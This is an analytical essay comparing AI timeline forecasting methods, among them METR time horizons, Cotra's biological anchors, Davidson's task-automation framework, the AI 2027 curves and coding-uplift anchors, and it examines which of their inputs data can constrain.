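The range is wider still outside software. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A forecast that uses a single time horizon for AI therefore depends on which tasks were used to measure it.

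Greenblatt thinks that only a small part of AI research is easy-to-check software work, such as writing an efficient version of an experiment from an exact specification or building a well-specified internal tool. Researchers often need an expensive training run to find out whether an idea works, and they need judgement to choose the idea and interpret the result. When he asked agents to improve something in AI research that was already well optimised, they made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They struggled to find good ideas and to decide which ones deserved time.

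He nevertheless raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He reasoned that agents this good at checkable work could speed up research considerably while people still supplied the ideas. He also took the results as a sign that AI in general was progressing faster than he had thought.

A small experiment supports the idea that better agents speed up checkable research work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them to work with Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. The task was ideal for agents because a script's running time is easy to measure. The experiment was only a pilot, and people were still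 directing the work.

### A fixed delay or a widening gap

Defenders of horizon-based forecasts can accept that real work is harder and still keep the method. If real horizons are always k times shorter than benchmark horizons, they reach any threshold log2(k) doublings later, which has the same effect as raising the threshold by a factor of k. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, Greenblatt's factor of two or three delays the date by four to six months, OpenAI's factor of 18 by 15 months, and Naam's factor of 33 by 18 months. These delays matter, but even the longest is shorter than the gaps between many of the forecasters' dates.

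If the gap widens, no fixed correction works. The delay keeps growing, and it is longest for the most distant thresholds. The conversion of OpenAI's figures suggests that its internal horizon doubled every five months, while METR's doubled every 3.6. Starting from October 2026, the dates for a 50% horizon of one month are:

| Tasks | Present horizon | Doubling time | Reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|
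| METR's benchmark | 40 hours | 3.6 months | Mid-2027 |
| Real work, constant gap | 2.2 hours | 3.6 months | Late summer 2028 |
| Real work, widening gap | 2.2 hours | 5 months | Mid-2029 |

By mid-2029 the gap would have grown from 18x to about 100x. That growth alone adds nine months to the forecast for month-long tasks and 14 months to the forecast for year-long ones.

Naam believes the gap is widening much faster than this, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew slowly between June and October. The rough conversion also gives slow growth at that reliability, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. At that rate, the 80% horizon would not reach one month until about 2041. But changing one success rate by five points moved the October figure from 16 minutes to 36, and with the higher figure the 80% horizon would have doubled about every five months, like the 50% horizon.

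The evidence suggests that the gap is widening slowly, at least for the tasks that researchers already hand to agents. In spring 2026 Greenblatt did not see the gap growing rapidly, and OpenAI's 50% horizons have grown quickly since then, though probably more slowly than METR's. Anthropic's figures also show rapid change in real work. The Rundown AI reports that the company estimates Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

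None of these figures includes much of the work that people still do themselves. Greenblatt thinks that AI's taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to do tasks, partly because they are harder to train with reinforcement learning. If he is right, the gap will widen as agents take over the checkable work and more of what remains depends on judgement. If people still had to do 20% of the work in AI research, research would go at most five times as fast, however long the agents' benchmark horizon became.

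## The charge that assumptions decide compute-requirement forecasts

Forecasters can compare a benchmark horizon with the real work it is supposed to predict. They can't check a compute requirement in the same way until somebody trains a system that meets it. Critics therefore suspect compute-threshold forecasts of prior dominance, meaning that the answer comes mainly from assumptions made before the data. The charge has two premises and a conclusion:

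1. The requirement could lie anywhere within many orders of magnitude (OOMs).
2. Nothing that researchers observe before the milestone measures it directly.
3. So the forecast mostly returns the weights that the forecaster gave to each possible requirement.

Most critics had Cotra's biological anchors in mind, but their complaints differed. Some thought the brain was a poor basis for estimating compute requirements. Others found the probabilities assigned to the anchors arbitrary. A few objected to a non-biological input, the rate at which algorithms improve. This last complaint is partly at odds with the charge, because the forecast date would then depend on that rate rather than on the anchors' probabilities.

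### What a training run can rule out

Few people dispute the first premise. Cotra's distribution gives noticeable probability to requirements from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

The second premise is close to a matter of arithmetic. If a training run of C FLOP does not produce transformative AI, it rules out requirements of C or less. Every larger requirement predicts exactly that result, so none of them gains on the others:

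`P(R | no milestone at C) = P(R) / P(requirement > C), for every R above C`

Cotra's inputs imply that the largest training run of 2030 would be equivalent to roughly 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and she gave an 8% chance that this would be enough for transformative AI. Effective compute has grown faster than she expected, so developers have probably reached that level already. Since transformative AI has not arrived, updating her forecast means removing about 8% of the probability and dividing the rest by 0.92, which doesn't change how likely the remaining requirements are relative to each other.

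A test by the blogger nostalgebraist shows how evenly Cotra spread the probability. If computing never became cheaper, her model would give a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. If it became about 900 times cheaper, the chance would be 52%, and with the full improvement she forecast, nearly nine million times, it would be 78%. The first step covers three OOMs and adds 18 points, and the second covers four and adds 26. Each OOM is worth about six points in both cases, so over this range the model comes close to a simple product:

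`probability added per year = probability per OOM × OOMs of growth per year`

The forecaster chooses the first factor but can measure the second, at least for past years. At six points per OOM, effective compute that grows 3.6x a year adds about 3.3 points a year, and growth of 10.7x adds about 6. The forecast does reflect the forecaster's weights, but it multiplies them by growth in effective compute, which data can correct.

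### Whether the brain is a guide at all

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejects the anchors themselves. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive in the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation differently, and that people miss this only because they understand neither well enough.

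He argues that the date depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute human-level AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available compute. In his view, averaging six anchors instead of using one does not help, because all six are irrelevant.

He also appeals to the track record. He says that Moravec's forecast for 2010 failed, and that Cotra's 2020 report fits Platt's Law, an old joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that these comparisons do little to undermine the report. The record is also less clear than it looks. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power for a humanlike machine by 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match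 it by 2030. Christiano reads this as a forecast for some time between those years. If Platt's Law held, Cotra's date should have moved a year later every year, but within two years she moved it ten years earlier.

Yudkowsky's argument about algorithms is better. If the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years, a program built with 2006 techniques could have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. He found this implausible because adding layers to the neural networks of 2006 soon stopped helping.

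Mark Xu, another commenter, argued that each algorithm benefits from extra compute only up to a point, but that better algorithms arrive at a fairly predictable rate. Forecasters can therefore convert later compute into its 2020 equivalent, much as later prices can be converted into 2020 dollars. Vanessa Kosoy asked what the requirement would mean if 2020 algorithms could reach the milestone only with an astronomical amount of compute. Kokotajlo replied that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough.

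An experiment with chess programs shows why Kosoy's question matters. Christiano estimated that modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used. But no practical amount of computing would have brought the 1995 software up to the standard of 2015. The measured gain from better algorithms is therefore about 50x at the 1995 standard and almost unlimited at the 2015 standard. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress had the same weakness because it was measured at an old standard, using networks that matched a 2012 result. Yudkowsky directed his argument at the anchors, but it is a stronger objection to that estimate.

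Events since 2021 have mostly supported the decision to track compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the scaling trends have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. Yudkowsky had suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design would stop producing gains at about the level people then expected of GPT-4. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also credits him with good reasons for expecting AI before 2050: either deep learning would succeed early, or researchers would find something better in the meantime.

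Carl Shulman had defended the focus on compute in the comments by pointing out that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour in AI research had grown by only a few. That is a good reason to think more compute brings more capable AI, but it doesn't justify using the brain's speed to estimate how much compute is enough, so this part of Yudkowsky's objection still stands.

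### How many years the spread is worth

The compute requirement can be very uncertain without making the date equally uncertain. Lowering the requirement from 10^36 to 10^32 FLOP in the date formula moves the milestone 7 years earlier at growth of 3.6x a year, and 4 years earlier at 10.7x. AI that speeds up research would further reduce the difference in dates.

The same formula can be applied to Cotra's anchors. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. With steady growth from there, effective compute would reach the median requirements after the following waits:

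| Anchor | Median requirement | Years after 2020 at 3.6x | Years after 2020 at 10.7x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 9 | 5 |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 14 | 8 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 21 | 11 |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 32 | 17 |

If estimates of the compute requirement differ by 13 orders of magnitude, the forecast dates differ by 23 years at the slower growth rate and by less than 13 years at the faster rate of 10.7x a year. These figures understate the wait for the distant anchors, because Cotra expected spending to hit a ceiling and few people expect compute to keep growing that fast into the late 2030s.

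*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the choice of horizon length matters very little compared with the error in the growth rate. That is true of small changes in horizon. For the medium-horizon anchor, the faster growth rate brings the date forward by about nine and a half years, while switching to the short-horizon anchor at the old rate brings it forward by six. But the short-horizon and long-horizon dates are nearly 13 years apart at the old rate, which is a larger difference than the growth error made, so a forecaster who firmly believed in one of those horizons would have been right to argue about the choice.

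The same review replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, so Cotra could have used the medium-horizon anchor alone. This answers the complaint that strange anchors, such as the evolution anchor, distort the result, but not the charge of prior dominance, because the anchors cancel only if the forecaster gives similar weight to both sides. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the model spreads probability over anchors with little grounding in engineering, and that most readers take away only the median. That median falls in the middle of the range because Cotra weighted the anchors that way.

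Assumptions inside a single anchor can matter as much as the weights given to the anchors. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computing speed. Marius Hobbhahn, in his version of the model, assumed about a third of the brain's speed. These guesses differ by 1.5 OOMs, but the difference in training compute is larger, because in Cotra's method a model with a higher computing speed also has more parameters and so needs more training examples. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so training compute differs by 1.5 × 1.8, or 2.7 OOMs. At growth of 3.6x a year, compute would take almost five years to cover that difference.

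Another defence is that the model can usefully set limits on the date without predicting it precisely. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, made this case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that the model "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and thought they almost certainly won't. But he argued that by 2060 developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He put the chance of its arrival at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

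This reply accepts both premises but uses the forecast only to limit how late AI might arrive. For that, the forecaster doesn't need to know which anchor is right, only that the largest is large enough. The limit does require compute to keep growing, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objects that under Cotra's own conservative inputs, developers would not come close to affording the evolution anchor this century. The limit also requires compute to be the main obstacle, and Karnofsky conceded that it probably isn't the only one.

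The limit on how early AI might arrive has done worse. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that Cotra's model gave less than 10% to dates as early as the median forecast in 2026. Neither limit has failed outright, because transformative AI has not arrived, but many forecasters now expect it in years the model treated as unlikely.

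### The input that few people argued about

Nostalgebraist's main complaint was that Cotra's model amounted to assuming that Moore's Law, the long decline in the price of computing, would continue. The 34% chance that remains without any such decline suggests that this complaint goes too far. But nostalgebraist also said, almost in passing, that readers should distrust the forecast of algorithmic progress, to which Cotra had given the least time. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that forecast to be the real problem.

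Hobbhahn's related complaint in 2022 was that fixed growth rates made the model overconfident. A forecaster who was certain of the medium-horizon median and considered only growth of 3.6x a year would rule out the 11-year wait that the table above gives for faster growth.

A missing range does not by itself show whether the forecast is too early or too late. Hobbhahn expected algorithms to improve faster, and with his other changes he got a median of about 2036. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* also criticises the use of fixed numbers but predicts slower hardware improvement, which gives a later date. Growth since then has been closer to what Hobbhahn expected.

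The best replies to the charge's conclusion are this history and the 40-year delay that Hadshar got by changing only the growth inputs to match the superforecasters' answers. That delay shows that the weights on the anchors cannot decide everything. Even the most aggressive of the superforecasters' inputs gave a median of about 2065.

With the superforecasters' growth rates, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer when asked directly was 3.75%. Some of the gap may come from inconsistency in their answers, since they also gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by the same year. Better data on growth would not have settled the disagreement, because the growth rates were their own. Most of the gap probably comes from the model's compute requirement and its assumption that transformative AI will arrive once there is enough compute.

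Another reply is that, with corrected inputs, the old model gives dates close to those of current forecasters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats this as a success for the method, while allowing that it might have been luck. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Crox also had to lower the compute requirement in Davidson's model to get such an early date, and because current forecasts could be wrong too. It shows that the old method doesn't always give a late date, but not that the requirement was right.

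### What partial automation adds

The second premise assumes that researchers learn nothing about the compute requirement until they meet it. This is true in Cotra's model, where AI either passes the threshold or doesn't. But in Davidson's model, AI takes over tasks gradually, so the share it can already do is evidence about how much compute the rest will take.

How much evidence depends on the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the compute needed for all tasks and for 20% of them. One formula in the model's code sets the whole curve from this gap. If the gap is G, AI that can do half the tasks needs G^(4/7) times less compute than AI that can do all of them, and AI that can do 5% needs G^(9.5/7) times less. Gaps of two and six OOMs, which fit Davidson's evidence about as well as his own estimate of four, leave these distances to full automation:

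| Share AI can already do | Distance if the gap is 2 OOMs | Distance if the gap is 6 OOMs | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 OOMs | 8.1 OOMs | 5.4 OOMs |
| 20% | 2 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| 50% | 1.1 OOMs | 3.4 OOMs | 2.3 OOMs |

Even when AI can do only 5% of the tasks, the uncertainty is less than half of the 13 orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors. By the time AI can do half the tasks, the uncertainty equals only about two years of growth at 10.7x a year. The charge that priors dominate is therefore much weaker against a forecast made late in this process than against one made in 2020, when there was almost no automation to observe.

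The forecaster still has to judge what share of tasks AI can do. Crox's guesses for late 2024 ran from 1% to 10%, and Kwa's for AI research in January 2026 ran from 25% to 50%. The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but keeps the estimate for 20% of tasks unchanged. The formula stretches the whole curve, so the compute needed for AI to do 5% of tasks falls by a factor of about 12. The forecast date for automating the first 6% of tasks then moves about two and a half years earlier, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about those tasks.

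## Whether a measured trend escapes that charge

Horizon-based forecasters can use a measurement of today's systems in the same unit as the threshold, which Cotra lacked in 2020. METR's tests give the present time horizon and its recent doubling time, and neither depends much on what the forecaster believed beforehand. The choice of statistical method also makes little difference. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the published 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but does not rule out any increase from zero to 50%. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a 50% increase brings a forecast forward by only two months.

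The charge that priors dominate the forecast therefore fails for two of its inputs. But the forecaster still has to choose a threshold horizon and assume a shape for the trend until it reaches that threshold.

### How long is long enough?

Suppose one forecaster thinks AI can automate research once agents finish tasks that take a person one working month, and another thinks the tasks must take a person ten working years. The second threshold is 120 times the first, or about 6.9 doublings. Their forecast dates will be 48 months apart if each doubling takes seven months, and 25 months apart if each takes 3.6 months.

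Real forecasters have disagreed by almost this much. In the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, Lifland put the threshold for a superhuman coder at ten years and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half, although they worked together with the same data.

A gap of two to four years is still much smaller than the 13 to 23 years between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors. The threshold horizon is a guess, but a wrong guess shifts the forecast date less than a wrong choice of anchor would, at least while horizons keep doubling this fast.

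Some of the longer thresholds don't even have a clear meaning. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. METR thinks there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a person.

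*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on LessWrong, objects to measuring difficulty by time, because tasks can be hard in many ways that have little to do with how long they take. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard.

A commenter replied that METR's trend is an empirical regularity and doesn't need a theory of difficulty behind it. Researchers also can't fully explain why larger language models predict text better, yet they rely on that trend. This is a good defence of extrapolating the horizon for another few doublings, but a weaker defence of treating a ten-year horizon as the threshold for automated research, because nobody has yet observed both and measured how they are related.

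New agents provide some evidence about the threshold. If an agent with a 40-hour horizon can't automate research, thresholds of 40 hours or less are wrong. As with Cotra's training runs, this doesn't show which longer threshold is right. But people can also watch the agent work and judge how much it still lacks, as Kokotajlo did when he cut his threshold from three years to one. This is still a judgement, but it rests on more evidence than a comparison with the brain does.

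### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* curves

The shape of the trend caused a longer argument. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. The forecasters had given 45% of the weight to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling took 4.5 months, so the time needed for all later doublings, however many there are, adds up to a finite total:

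`4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months`

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, however long or short it is today. titotal noted that an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon at the same time as one with a horizon of 15 minutes.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months.

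When run backwards, the model implied that AI had slowed research in 2022 to 0.6 times its normal speed, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had slightly sped up algorithmic progress.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters agreed that the backward run had uncovered a programming error. The code was supposed to interpolate only the part of the speedup above 1x, but it interpolated the whole speedup. Halfway to a superhuman coder, it gave a speedup of 3.06x instead of 1.87x. Fixing the error moved the median forecast nine months later.

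The changes, along with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the forecasters themselves, involved no new measurement of AI. They moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal had also noticed that the line *AI 2027* printed over METR's data did not come from the model. The forecasters conceded this too, and later found that another error had made the line rise too fast in 2025.

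They defended the shape of the curve and said they should have given it more than 45%. They argued that an AI with a nanosecond horizon would also have slower doublings, so the whole curve should move later instead of starting lower. That is consistent, but it makes the date of the infinite horizon depend only on the present doubling time and on how much faster each doubling gets. METR can measure the present doubling time. If each doubling took 5% less time instead of 10%, the infinite horizon would be 90 months away instead of 45.

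### Must the trend become faster than exponential?

The main argument for a faster-than-exponential trend, which METR's researchers also made in their original paper, has four steps:

1. AI will eventually be better than people at coding tasks of every length.
2. Such an AI would succeed at least 80% of the time at every length, so its 80% horizon would be infinite.
3. Developers will reach this point with a finite amount of effective compute.
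4. If every doubling took the same amount of effective compute, the horizon would still be finite at that point. So later doublings must take less.

The second step is the weakest. METR grades agents on whether they succeed, not on whether they do better than people. If people succeed at a very long task 5% of the time and an AI succeeds 30% of the time, the AI is better than people but its 80% horizon is shorter than that task. The original *AI 2027* write-up had mentioned this problem.

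*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* describes how it could happen. Long tasks have many steps, and an AI that sometimes makes a mistake it can't recover from will eventually make one. If ε is the chance of such a mistake per hour of human work, and is small, then:

`P(success on a task of t hours) = e^(−εt)`

`80% horizon = 0.22 / ε`

If an AI has a 0.1% chance of failing in each hour of a task, its 80% horizon is about 220 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and only an error rate of zero makes it infinite. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon therefore grows exponentially and no faster.

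The essay leaves open whether growth will stay exponential. METR's longer tasks have more steps, but they are also harder. If agents fail mostly because they aren't clever enough to find the solution, the horizon could grow faster than exponentially until random mistakes become the main limit.

Lifland replies to this kind of objection by imagining human coders sped up 100 times, who can try a task 100 times in the time allowed. If they can recognise a success, each attempt needs only a 1.6% chance of working for the overall chance to exceed 80%. A superintelligent AI might be more like a coder sped up a million times, so even a tiny chance of success per attempt would be enough.

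This works for a program that either passes its tests or doesn't, but less well for research, where it is often hard to tell which of 100 attempts was the good one.

If the argument is right, growth must speed up at some point, but possibly not until long after agents have passed the threshold that matters. Lifland has a separate reason to expect the speed-up sooner. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Those skills carry over between long tasks, so improving them should help with all long tasks at once. He guessed from his own coding experience that the effect would become substantial at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months.

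titotal had the opposite intuition. An amateur can often get through a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects, so later doublings might be harder.

In *Time horizon limitations*, METR accepts that there is a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, but says there is little data on how strong the effect will be.

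The choice of the doubling-difficulty parameter, which describes how the effective compute needed for each doubling compares with that needed for the last, therefore rests largely on intuition. Lifland's median was 0.92. He ruled out values like 0.7 partly because they fit the past badly. He also guessed how hard successive doublings would be, then checked what value his guesses implied. He called the result weak evidence, but still substantial compared with anything else available.

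The parameter matters most for distant thresholds. The table below starts from an 80% horizon of one hour and a first doubling that takes four months, and assumes that effective compute grows steadily:

| Threshold horizon | Doublings | Parameter 0.92 | Parameter 1 | Parameter 1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 7.4 | 23 months | 30 months | 38 months |
| Ten working years | 14.3 | 35 months | 57 months | 100 months |
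| 128 working years | 18 | 39 months | 72 months | 149 months |

The three shapes give dates within 15 months of one another with a one-month threshold, but more than nine years apart with a 128-year threshold. The AI Futures Model gives an even wider range because its compute growth slows, which also makes the later doublings take longer. The swing that Kwa reported for METR, from 2028 to 2049 for the Automated Coder (AC), is about as large as the range of Cotra's anchors at the slower growth rate she expected.

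### What the measurements can and can't tell apart

In principle, METR's data could show which shape is right. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested whether they do. Moss reanalysed the Time Horizon 1.1 results with a model from educational testing that gives every AI an ability and every task a difficulty. Ability could then grow over time along one of four curves. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave different dates for a 50% horizon (95% intervals in brackets):

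| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

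If we exclude the curve that levels off, the choice of curve shape moves the forecast date for a one-month task horizon by ten months and the date for a 125-year horizon by two and a half years. The intervals are also too narrow, because Moss treated the human completion times as exact.

Moss wrote of choosing between the shapes, "Your priors rule here." The prior did dominate for another curve Moss tried, on which ability becomes infinite on some date. Moss started with a rough guess at that date, and fitting the model to all of METR's data barely changed the estimate.

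Kwa objected that Moss had left out the models from before 2023, and expected the full history to favour a straight line or something slightly steeper. Moss added the older data and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well. The data were still of some use, because the power law could have bent either way and the fit gave no support to growth slower than exponential.

METR has since found the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as the trend since 2019. This fits a curve that keeps getting steeper, but it also fits a lasting switch to a faster exponential or a temporary burst. The trend had already sped up by December 2025, when Kokotajlo, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, doubted that a steepening curve was the cause, because scores on other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially. He thought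 the rapid scaling up of reinforcement learning since 2024 was a more likely cause, and expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average once companies could no longer keep that up.

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis makes the trend's shape harder to interpret. Because half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, an AI whose underlying ability grows steadily will pass quickly through that range, and its horizon will seem to accelerate and then slow down. A single doubling-difficulty parameter can't describe this, because it assumes the difficulty of each doubling changes by the same factor every time.

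Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend. They plotted their own estimates of each AI's ability on a rescaled axis, and the points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's graph may be a good record of improving ability even where the lengths on its axis are somewhat wrong.

But a forecaster needs those lengths to be accurate at the threshold, which is far beyond METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian studied 228 tasks, which take people at most about 30 hours. They see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same roughly straight relationship between human time and difficulty. If difficulty is flat between month-long and year-long tasks, agents could cross that range in a few months. If it rises steeply, they could be stuck there for years, and no one could have foreseen this from the present data.

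### When the equations change more than the evidence

The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on a measured trend, but its dates have moved a surprising amount for other reasons. When the group published later dates in December 2025, it wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the modelling improvements behind them had changed its views more than new empirical evidence had. METR's data was therefore not a good reason to trust the April 2025 dates, which also depended on modelling choices that the group later revised.

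The measurements may still have been relevant. Most of the redesign concerned how much AI speeds up research before the milestone, and a compute-threshold model that includes such a feedback loop has the same problem.

In its next revision, in early 2026, AI Futures Project kept the equations mostly the same and moved its dates for AC earlier largely because of new measurements. Data can clearly change a horizon-based forecast once the modellers stop rebuilding it. It is harder to say whether the equations are now good enough to leave alone, because in November they turned out to have badly underestimated how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

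### Replacing task length with coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project tried to rely less on the threshold horizon and the shape of the horizon trend by setting the compute requirement for AC mainly from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a five-month doubling time for uplift minus 1, and a threshold of 20x, which put AC 21 months away.

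The advantage is that only about four doublings remain. The 21 months become 19 if each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, and 24 if each takes 8% more. The same two assumptions moved the date by more than nine years when the threshold was a horizon of 128 working years. The full model predicts that uplift will grow somewhat faster than exponentially as AC gets close, but with so few doublings left, this hardly changes the date.

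The threshold is also less uncertain. The full model's median uplift at AC is 32x, and Kokotajlo chose 20x for the simple version, a difference that changes the forecast date by less than four months. Even a threshold of 100x would add only a year.

The difficulty has moved to the present level, which was the best-measured part of the horizon-based forecast. Here are the dates when one input changes and the others stay at Kokotajlo's medians:

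| Changed input | Time from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo considered several estimates of present uplift. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave a geometric mean of 4x, while a METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on 2x after also considering a private estimate by Greenblatt. Someone else could settle on 1.5x or 3x from the same evidence.

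The doubling time depends even more on the surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x, then 4x seven months later. Uplift minus 1 had grown from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Part of that growth came from the release of Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, felt that progress was slower.

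Staff surveys have a known weakness, since an earlier METR study found that people systematically overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The effect on the forecast depends on whether the exaggeration is constant. Suppose employees always report three times the true value of uplift minus 1. Then the reported growth rate is correct and only the starting point is wrong. A reported 4x is really 2x, and AC arrives eight months later than in the survey-based forecast. But if employees become more enthusiastic as the models improve, the reported growth rate is also too high, and every remaining doubling will take longer than expected.

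Before the group adopted uplift, Kwa had argued that it could give much tighter estimates than the time horizon, partly because even rough figures can rule out some futures. If AI was doing 37.5% of AI research at the start of 2026 and at most 20% a year earlier, the odds that AI can do a given piece of work rose about 2.4-fold that year. At that pace, AI would be doing 95% of the work by the end of 2029. Kwa thought this counted against a date as late as 2049.

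Lifland was sceptical because there was little evidence about present uplift or how it changes over time. He and Kwa agreed that direct measurements of uplift could plausibly become the better guide by the end of 2026. Repeating a randomised trial every few months with the same kind of engineers would help far more than another survey, because it would measure both the present level of uplift and its growth rate without relying on self-reported productivity.

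### Whether three anchors count as three

The group's third anchor, the leading AI developer's annual revenue, has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue is easy to measure, and if it grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in guessing its level at AC shifts the forecast date by about 15 months.

But revenue is only loosely connected to research, since it can rise because a company raises its margins or gives customers more of its computing power. The modellers also expected revenue growth to slow soon, so they used a median rate of 5x to 7x a year instead of the 10x Anthropic had managed for several years.

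Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for all three anchors before he saw that they gave almost the same date for AC. How much confidence that agreement deserves depends on how closely the errors are related. If three estimates are equally uncertain and the correlation between each pair of errors is ρ, averaging them is as good as having this many independent estimates:

`3 / (1 + 2ρ)`

With no correlation, that is three. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.5, and at 0.8 it is barely more than one.

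The measured parts of the three anchors are fairly independent. A mistake in METR's tasks would not affect Anthropic's staff surveys, and a mistake in either would not affect a company's accounts. But the unmeasured parts share sources of error. Kokotajlo chose all three thresholds, and someone who expects AC soon will tend to find a low threshold plausible each time. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift parameters. All three anchors also depend on the same projection of effective compute, so an error in that projection would make all of them wrong.

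Comparing forecasters is a better test than comparing anchors. Switching anchors hardly changed Kokotajlo's date, but Lifland's overall median was more than two years later, even though he used the same model and public evidence. The three anchors therefore look more like three measures of one person's view than three separate forecasts.

Forecasters could make the agreement more informative by having different people choose the thresholds without seeing one another's answers. They could also record what each anchor predicts for the next six months. If the anchors all give the same date for AC but different growth rates for uplift or revenue before then, at least one of them will soon be wrong.

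### Which inputs data can change

Neither family of forecasts consists only of assumptions, and neither is free of them. Data can already change some inputs, while others will stay uncertain until AI gets much closer to the milestone:

| Forecast | Data can change now | Data can't settle yet |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Growth of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency | The compute requirement, apart from ruling out amounts that developers have passed |
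| Davidson's framework | The same growth rates and, roughly, the share of tasks AI can do | The effective FLOP gap and the shape of the automation curve |
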